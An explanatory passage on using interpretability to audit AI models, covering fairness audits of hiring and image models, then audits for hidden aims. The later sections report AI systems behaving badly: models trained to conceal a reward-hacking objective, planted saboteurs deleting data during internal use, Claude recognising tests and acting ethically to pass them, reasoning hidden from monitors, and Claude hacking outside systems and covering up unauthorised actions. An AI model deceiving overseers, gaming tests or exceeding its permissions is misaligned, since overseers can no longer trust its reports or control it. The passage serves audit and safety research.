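When the right answers are known, error rates measure how often the model's decisions differ from them. The false negative rate is the share of suitable applicants the model rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants it selects. A model can have equal error rates for two groups and still select them at different rates. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women are suitable, and the model selects 70% of suitable applicants and 10% of unsuitable ones, whatever their sex. It then selects 350 + 50 = 400 men and 280 + 60 = 340 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.85 times the men's.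 Whether this is fair depends partly on how the firm decided who was suitable, since that judgement may have been biased too.

Auditors can also test individual decisions by changing only the protected attribute, for example by submitting the same application under a man's name and a woman's. If the decision changes, the model is using what the name suggests about the applicant. This test needs no access to the model's internals.

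### Noodles and stereotypes in image models

Feature visualisation has exposed at least one shortcut that nobody was looking for. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran a million photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations at one random position in each image. They placed similar sets of activations close together on a map, divided the map into a grid, and generated a picture of the average activations in each cell. They also estimated which categories each cell supported.

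When Carter and colleagues compared "frying pan" with "wok", some of the pictures on the wok side looked like noodles. OpenAI, where some of the team worked, reports that adding noodles to the corner of a frying-pan photograph made the network misclassify it 45% of the time. For each of several pairs of categories, the team tested ten such patches on 1,000 photographs of the original category. The patches changed the network's classification to the intended category in about two out of five cases.

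The network treats noodles as evidence of a wok, and OpenAI compares this fault to bias because noodles often appear with woks but do not make a pan a wok. A hiring model might similarly favour a hobby that is more common among men. The activation atlas also gave a more direct hint of bias, since its pictures of people had a uniform skin colour. Carter and colleagues suspect that this reflects the training photographs. To find out whether it harms anyone, an auditor would have to compare the network's error rates on photographs of people with different skin colours.

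CLIP, which learned to match images with text, contains more troubling associations. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied its neurons using feature visualisation and dataset examples. According to OpenAI's summary, they found a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

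These neurons are good reason to test any system built on CLIP, but they don't show how often such a system would mistreat someone, because other neurons may distinguish things that one neuron responds to in the same way. An auditor who searches for a race neuron and finds none also can't conclude that the model has no information about race. CLIP can often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, yet the researchers found no San Francisco neuron.

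### Tracing gender through GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) measured which components affect a biased output. After "The nurse said that", one GPT-2 model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They then kept "nurse" in the sentence but replaced the activations of selected components with those from the "man" sentence, a form of activation patching.

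One test of gender bias in GPT-2 small used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could complete with "was caring" or "was screaming". Swapping "she" for "he" should make no difference to a model without stereotypes about nurses and farmers, so the attention heads that respond to the swap plausibly carry bias. Changing 10 of the model's 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them.

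The evidence from "The nurse said that" is harder to interpret. Even a model that gave "he" and "she" equal probabilities after "nurse" should give "he" a higher probability than "she" after "man". Some of the neurons with large effects may therefore represent only the ordinary meaning of "man". Both experiments measure word choices, and a model that gives "she" a higher probability after "nurse" might still rate male and female applicants for a nursing job equally.

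### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used a circuit to repair a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. They deliberately trained it on data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so it could succeed by detecting either profession or gender. Their repair procedure, SHIFT, has four steps:

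1. Find the sparse autoencoder features that affect the classifier's answers.
2. Have a person read examples for each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original data with those features still removed.

The circuit had 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses:

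| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Correct in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The third column counts "professor" as a guess of male and "nurse" as a guess of female, so 50% means that the answers contain no information about gender. The first two columns imply that the original classifier correctly classified 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of female professors and male nurses. SHIFT changed these figures to about 93% and 85%, though the classifier still misjudged 24% of one group.

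Human judgement mattered in choosing which features to remove. When the researchers used gender labels to choose the 55 features instead, accuracy in the worst group was only 62.9%, and it was 41.5% when they chose neurons the same way. However, the classifier used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and the researchers had built the gender shortcut into the data themselves.

Later studies have improved on these results with the same biographies. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that autoencoders specialised for the subject raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used a faster method to find circuits, which needed fewer features and matched or slightly exceeded SHIFT's accuracy. *SAEBench* made the procedure an automatic test of autoencoders by replacing the human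 judge with a classifier trained to detect the unwanted signal. This version needs labels for that signal, whereas SHIFT was designed to work without them.

### Hiring decisions and the reasons models give

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) studied a task closer to real use, in which language models were asked whether to interview applicants whose CVs were identical except for names that suggested race and gender. The prompts told the models not to discriminate.

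With simple prompts, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White applicants and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from one company's description left gaps of similar size.

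The models' written reasoning did not disclose the bias. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in it. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the name changed, but its reasoning never acknowledged this. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used the same CVs and also found race and gender biases that models left out of their reasoning. The effects were smaller, at 3–5% compared with 6–12% in the first study, and one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, mentioned demographic factors more often than the others.

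Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models. They ran a separate set of artificial examples through each model, averaged the activations for each group, and used the difference to find a direction u for race and another for gender. At every layer and token, they changed the activation v to:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u measures how far the activation lies along the direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If those averages are 6 and 2, then b is 4, so the edit moves applicants at 5.5 and 2.5 both to 4. It leaves the parts of the activation at right angles to u unchanged.

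The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1 point. It also worked when the CVs had no names but mentioned either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. A college can signal more than race, but a race direction found from other examples reduced the gap, which suggests that the models were inferring race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

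This study is the best evidence that work on a model's internals can reduce unfair treatment in a realistic task. However, the method needed only a difference between two averages, not a circuit or a sparse autoencoder. The study covered only two racial groups and two genders, and most of the prompts had no detailed job description.

Audits from 2026 found that bias in LLM hiring decisions has changed direction. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicants' names. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White-associated name in 953 pairs and only the Black-associated name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Every later model either had no significant gap or favoured Black-associated names, by up to 3.01 points. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models favoured women on Japanese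 CVs, and an instruction to ignore gender made no meaningful difference.

### Equal decisions with unequal activations

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, argue that auditors should look inside a model even when its decisions appear fair. They gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names, and found no bias in its approvals. However, the difference between the two groups' activations grew through nearly all the layers. Adding this difference back at certain middle layers reversed almost all the decisions in some tests. The effect was much stronger in one direction than the other, and in another model, Qwen2.5, the opposite direction was stronger.

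The researchers multiplied the average difference by between 5 and 40, so the altered activations may have been unlike any that occur in a real application. As with the dormant pathways in the last section, the result shows that an intervention can change decisions, but it doesn't show that the model normally decides this way. Their other tests are more relevant to a lender. A second language model could rewrite the prompt to produce significant bias without explicitly asking for it, and retraining fewer than 6,000 numbers in one layer made the model consistently biased. The model's fairness therefore depends on nobody changing the prompt or the weights in a way that introduces bias.

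Tripathy and Buckmann could not trace the racial difference to particular sparse autoencoder features. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) also found that information about race and ethnicity was spread over many features, with emphases that varied between models. An auditor who turns off one feature labelled "race" may therefore leave most of the information in place.

### A gap that remains after a repair

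The firm from the start of this section shows how a repair can look complete from inside the model. Suppose an auditor finds a gender feature in its hiring model and silences it. The model still selects 40% of men, but now selects 34% of women instead of 28%:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 400 of 1,000 | 280 of 1,000 | 0.70 |
| After silencing the gender feature | 400 of 1,000 | 340 of 1,000 | 0.85 |

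The repair has halved the gap from 12 points to 6. The rest comes from a proxy, meaning information associated with gender. Half of the women, but none of the men, live in a postcode near a women's college where the firm recruits. The model marks down applicants from that postcode because earlier employees with long commutes tended to leave. It selects 28% of the 500 women who live there and 40% of the other 500, for a total of 140 + 200 = 340 of the 1,000 women.

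The auditor could now find that the gender feature is inactive on every application and conclude that the model ignores gender. That might be true, because the model uses the postcode as a sign of a long commute. But women are still less likely to get an interview, and the auditor can learn this only from the selection rates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research showing that hiring tools can disadvantage a group even when their inputs leave out protected attributes.

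The edit by Karvonen and Marks worked on one proxy, college affiliation, probably because the models used colleges to infer race. It might not work on a postcode that affects the decision in some other way. More thorough erasure has the same limit. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) removed gender from representations of biographies so well that three kinds of classifier were only 0.6–3.1 percentage points more accurate at predicting it than always guessing the more common gender. This is a strong result about the representations, but it does not measure whether later decisions treat men and women equally.

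The selection rates cannot show the cause of the gap. The model with equal error rates also selected 40% of men and 34% of women, but its gap came from a difference in how many men and women were suitable. Someone who saw only the two percentages could not tell that model from the one that penalises a postcode. Error rates would help if the firm had a trustworthy record of who was suitable. Changing only the postcode on copies of the applications would identify the cause directly, but the auditor would first have to suspect the postcode.

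### Whether simpler tests would have been enough

Inspection is most useful when an auditor does not know what to suspect or lacks the data for a test. For example, an auditor would not normally check whether adding noodles to a picture of a frying pan makes an image classifier label it a wok. In the SHIFT experiment, the training data contained no male nurses or female professors, so no test on those data could have separated gender from profession. Inspection can also connect an observed disparity to its cause. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) proposes starting with a measured disparity, linking it to internal features, and then changing those features to test the link.

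However, simpler tests could have found most of these faults. Pasting various objects into photographs would have revealed the noodle problem, and Carter and colleagues accept that another approach would probably find such patches more systematically. Testing the occupation classifier on a few dozen biographies of male nurses would have revealed its reliance on gender, and training on balanced data corrected this about as well as SHIFT with retraining. Karvonen and Marks found the hiring gaps by comparing decisions, and used the models' internals only to reduce them. Sparse autoencoders may add little even for detecting a known concept in activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that ordinary logistic regression often performed better than a classifier based on a sparse autoencoder feature when the test texts differed from the training texts.

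An auditor should therefore start with selection rates, error rates and paired applications, using prompts as close as possible to those the firm will use. Inspection becomes worthwhile if these tests reveal a gap that nobody can explain, or if the auditor cannot use the data to separate the protected attribute from a legitimate one. There is less evidence that inspection finds unfair treatment nobody suspected. The CLIP neurons are promising leads, but the noodle shortcut, which researchers confirmed in the network's answers, involved cookware rather than the treatment of people.

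## Auditing for hidden aims and dangerous behaviour

An auditor may examine a model to find a fault that nobody has specified, to explain an incident, or to show that a dangerous fault is absent. Finding a fault is the easiest of these tasks, because one clear example proves that it exists. Explaining an incident requires ruling out other causes of the same behaviour, and showing that a fault is absent requires making a claim about every input the model might receive.

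Testing a model's outputs can put an upper bound on how often a fault occurs. If the fault appears in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that none of n random conversations shows it is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is about 5%, so 3,000 clean conversations are fairly good evidence that the fault occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. A model that holds ten million conversations a day could still show it thousands of times daily. The calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Inspecting the model's internals might help where these assumptions fail, because a hidden aim could leave traces in the activations even when the model's answers look harmless.

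### Planting a fault for auditors to find

Researchers can score an auditing method only if they already know the right answer, so they test methods on models in which they planted a fault. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise from earlier that year in which four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective.

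The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, and the researchers also trained their model to conceal that it did so. Developers use reward models to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model is a second network that scores the chatbot's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores only estimate what people would prefer, and they contain systematic biases. For example, if a reward model adds one point to any answer with a bulleted list, an answer that deserves 6 points scores 7 with a list and beats an answer without a list that deserves 6.5.

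Direct questioning works poorly on such a model because it was trained to hide the answer. Auditors might notice its odd habits one at a time, but a habit such as adding an unnecessary list looks harmless on its own, so they would also have to discover that the habits share a purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues released an open version of the model, with datasets, so that others could test their own methods on it. Methods that succeed on this model may not find faults that arise by accident in ordinary training, since deliberate training could leave clearer traces.

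Anthropic has since used a blind auditing game to test whether its own audits would expose a model that was trying to sabotage the company. It trained three versions of an internal model to do things like delete data, make unwanted changes that broke code, or answer questions unhelpfully. They did this when Anthropic used them internally, but generally not otherwise.

A fault that depends on the setting is easy to miss. Suppose a model sabotages 10% of internal tasks, but only one in 200 of the auditor's conversations resembles an internal task. The auditor would expect to see sabotage in one conversation out of 2,000, and would have a 61% chance of seeing none in 1,000. If every conversation resembled an internal task, 1,000 conversations would contain about 100 cases of sabotage.

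Recording activations doesn't remove this difficulty. If the features behind the sabotage become active only during internal work, an auditor who uses other prompts won't see them. The weights contain the behaviour whatever the prompt, but researchers can't yet read a large language model's weights well enough to find it.

Anthropic calls its saboteurs "overt" because it didn't train them to hide the sabotage or evade auditors. It would therefore be worrying if an audit missed them, but an audit that caught them might still miss a model that hides its behaviour.

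### When the model recognises the test

A model can also spoil an audit by recognising that it is being tested. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

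Anthropic's interpretability researchers responded by subtracting a direction associated with recognising a test from the model's activations:

h′ = h − αv

Here h is the activation, v is a direction of length 1, and α sets how much of v to subtract. If h = (3, 4) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the activation along v is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Subtracting 4v gives (0.6, 0.8), which reduces the activation along v to 1. With this kind of change, Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time.

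The result mattered because it corrected a misleading score before Anthropic released the model. It required neither a circuit nor a list of features. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues that simple steering worked better in this case than more complex methods.

The 8% rate, however, is for the altered model. Large changes to activations can disrupt a model, so this figure is good evidence about the original only if equally large ones in unrelated directions do not cause similar misbehaviour. The change also removed only part of the model's suspicion that it was being tested, so it might misbehave more often if it had no such suspicion.

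Anthropic looked for the same problem in Claude Mythos. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the company's system card (the report that accompanies a new model) describes a linear probe for test awareness. The probe suggested that Mythos was aware of being tested 8–17% of the time. A high reading doesn't prove that this awareness affected the model's behaviour, so Anthropic also suppressed the direction the probe measures to see whether the behaviour changed.

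Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about how they will be judged in a test). These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in production, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

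A test score can therefore be too high or too low. OpenAI suggests that this depends partly on how the model interprets the test's purpose, which inspecting the model's internals might help to reveal. The three approaches in OpenAI's post all rely on behaviour instead: running fixed tests, watching what models do in real use, and having AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour.

### Simple probes and sparse autoencoders

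A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation vector by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · x + b

Researchers set the weights w and the constant b using labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. The model has already computed the activations x, so a probe adds very little computation.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to detect harmful requests in unfamiliar kinds of text better than ordinary probes. An ordinary probe uses the whole activation vector and can pick up incidental signals, such as the length or format of the harmful requests in its training data. A classifier that used only a few interpretable features might rely more on the harmful content itself. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this prediction was largely false. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning,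 which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

Similarly, the Astral Codex Ten essay reports that attempts to use feature lists for practical work, such as detecting lies, generally did no better than simpler methods. The comparison with logistic regression in the last section is consistent with this.

Absorption is one possible reason. A classifier that uses only a general feature for dangerous chemicals could miss a request about a poison that has its own feature. A linear probe can still detect the request because it uses the whole activation.

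The DeepMind team now thinks it used the wrong measure of progress for much of 2024. It compared autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity, but couldn't say how a smaller error would be useful. It now prefers "proxy tasks", which are measurable tasks that stand in for a real safety goal. One example is detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar text, since a method that fails at this is unlikely to be a good monitor.

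The team still finds autoencoders useful for discovering unexpected things, since they produce features that nobody specified in advance. Someone who trains a probe has to decide beforehand what it should detect, so probes are better suited to watching for known faults and autoencoders to looking for unknown ones.

Even an accurate probe raises many false alarms when what it detects is rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and a probe detects 95% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 95 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. The probe can still be useful, because a slower check then has to cover only about 10,000 conversations. But it misses five harmful conversations, so an unflagged conversation isn't necessarily safe.

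Probes also become less reliable if developers use them to train the model. The Astral Codex Ten essay gives the example of a model that represents cats in the direction (0.8, 0, 0.35). If training penalises activity in that direction but still rewards the model for doing well on text about cats, the model may start representing cats in another direction, such as (0, 0.9, 0). The old probe would then compute 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0 = 0, even though the model still uses the concept. If the penalised concept were deception, the developer could end up with a deceptive model and a probe that no longer detects the deception.

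### Hidden reasoning and incident investigations

Developers can also monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. This works only if the important steps appear in the text. In the hiring experiments described in the last section, models made different decisions depending on the applicant's name and never mentioned it.

Monitoring models through their written reasoning may be getting harder. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore wants to develop white-box monitoring, which examines a model's activations directly.

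Lindsey also describes a growing need to investigate incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions their instructions did not allow. Anthropic's interpretability team has worked on reports about several of these cases, including one from cybersecurity testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Alignment*, the web page of Anthropic's alignment team, also lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use.

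These investigations often depend on what a model represented when it acted. Suppose an agent in a security exercise breaks into a real company's server. It may have mistaken the server for part of the exercise, or it may have recognised that the server was real and continued anyway. The log of its commands could be identical in both cases, but the remedies differ. Clearer boundaries might prevent the mistake, while knowingly continuing would suggest a problem with the model's training.

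An investigator could replay the log and use a probe to see whether the model represented the server as simulated. They could then suppress the direction the probe uses and check whether the model still attacked. If it stopped, this would support the innocent explanation, that the model attacked because it represented the server as simulated. The investigator would also have to try equally large changes in other directions, because almost any strong disruption might stop a complicated attack.

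An incident is easier to investigate than a hypothetical fault because the prompt and the harmful action are already known. However, in the circuit experiments described earlier, several explanations fitted the same behaviour, so an investigator who stops at the first plausible cause may blame the wrong one.

The developer also has an interest in which cause it finds. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained about a letter the company sent to Congress. The letter attributed incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders to a "misconfiguration" and said they were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that statement. The company was investigating its own models in these cases, as it was when it measured whether Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos recognised tests. The episode is a good reason to let someone else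 repeat the analysis, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's technical findings were wrong.

### What the laboratories now expect from interpretability

In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, presented interpretability as a way to diagnose faults in models and wrote that working out how models think and operate seemed "a task of overriding importance". He hoped researchers could look inside a model and find problems that didn't show in its answers.

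Nanda has become less optimistic about how far this can go. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He doesn't expect researchers to understand models well enough to give the "robust guarantees" that some people want. In his introduction to the interview, Wiblin summarises Nanda as warning that the most ambitious version of the project is "probably dead".

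To certify that a model never deceives anyone, researchers would have to account for every mechanism that could produce deception, including those in the parts of the model they can't explain. An incomplete list of features may be enough to find one deceptive mechanism, but it can't rule out others.

In December 2025 Nanda's team at DeepMind announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now chooses problems it considers important for making advanced AI go well and measures its progress on them. It starts with simple methods and uses more complicated ones only where those fail. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that partial understanding has already been useful for safety, while near-complete understanding still seems far away. It doesn't claim that complete reverse-engineering is impossible or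 that everyone should stop working on it.

One reader replied that this attitude discourages important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, so a rule favouring research with a clear use within ten years might have excluded their work. Another reader answered that most progress comes from many limited improvements, so researchers who expect such improvements to reduce risk should generally pursue them.

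The disagreement is partly about time. If dangerous models are only a few years away, a probe that works now may be more useful than a theory that takes decades. But if limited methods fail against models that conceal their aims, researchers who had given up on deeper understanding would have nothing to replace them with. Cammarata's finding that most neurons have one main meaning has encouraged the optimists, although Mowshowitz does not think it shows that interpretability will soon be solved.

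Anthropic's change of direction is significant because it had long been committed to the more ambitious programme. Lindsey writes that the interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but that over the past year it has given more attention to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities now include detecting misaligned reasoning that models don't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues to do basic research, including on how models generalise from their training.

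Barez and colleagues, writing a month earlier, centred their survey on whether understanding models "actually make[s] them safer". They consider it unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural methods handle badly. They treat the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six approaches. The other four are studying how models learn, tracing behaviour back to its causes over time, having models explain themselves, and automating the research.

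The survey also lists ways interpretability could make safety worse. A partial or incorrect explanation may give developers false confidence, a method that works in the laboratory may fail in use, and attackers may exploit what researchers learn about a model. Interpretability also takes money and staff away from other safety work. False confidence is the most relevant risk for audits, because a developer could release a dangerous model after finding a reassuring circuit.

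### What outside auditors need

What an outside auditor can do depends on what the developer provides:

| Access | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Answers only | Question the model, run tests and compare paired prompts |
| Activations on chosen prompts | Use probes and see which features are active |
| Weights | Ablate, patch and steer the model, and trace its circuits |
| Training data and internal records | Look for causes in training and replay incidents |

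The more elaborate methods require more than access to the model's weights. To draw attribution graphs, for example, an auditor also needs a transcoder trained for that model. If the developer supplies the transcoder, the auditor doesn't have to train one but has to trust a tool made by the company under examination. Training data can be just as important, since documents that encouraged a hidden aim would be evidence that didn't depend on interpreting features.

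Time also limits audits, because tracing a whole reply can take weeks. An auditor with a few days before a release has to choose a handful of prompts to trace, and quick probes and output tests are the obvious way to choose them.

Anthropic has offered outsiders some opportunity to check its conclusions. Its safety policy provides for a risk report on its models every three to six months. However, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company says only that it will "work towards a practice of" comprehensive, public external review, and it can change the policy at any time. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low. Reviewing a report differs from examining a model because the reviewer sees mainly the evidence the developer chose to collect.

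Evaluators who work inside a company could see more. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*, from December 2026, that OpenAI is allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators". They could repeat a white-box investigation if the terms gave them access to the weights, the company's interpretability tools and its incident records, but not if they could only attend meetings.

Amodei wants the law to require such access. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes the proposals Amodei published on 30 November 2026. Companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would also test the model, and embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. Regulators could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if they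 considered the risks unacceptable.

These proposals for new legislation would bind developers only if lawmakers adopted them, and their details are in dispute. An earlier, leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden a significant amount of state law. Mowshowitz thought it was "not clearly superior to passing nothing", and Calvin objected that the bill would make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system.

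Mandatory access would let outsiders check a developer's explanation of an incident and search for faults the developer missed. Regulators would still need a rule for cases when auditors find nothing. They could reasonably require auditors to first test their methods on models with planted faults and report how many faults they missed, since finding nothing with a method that misses half the planted faults is weak evidence of safety.
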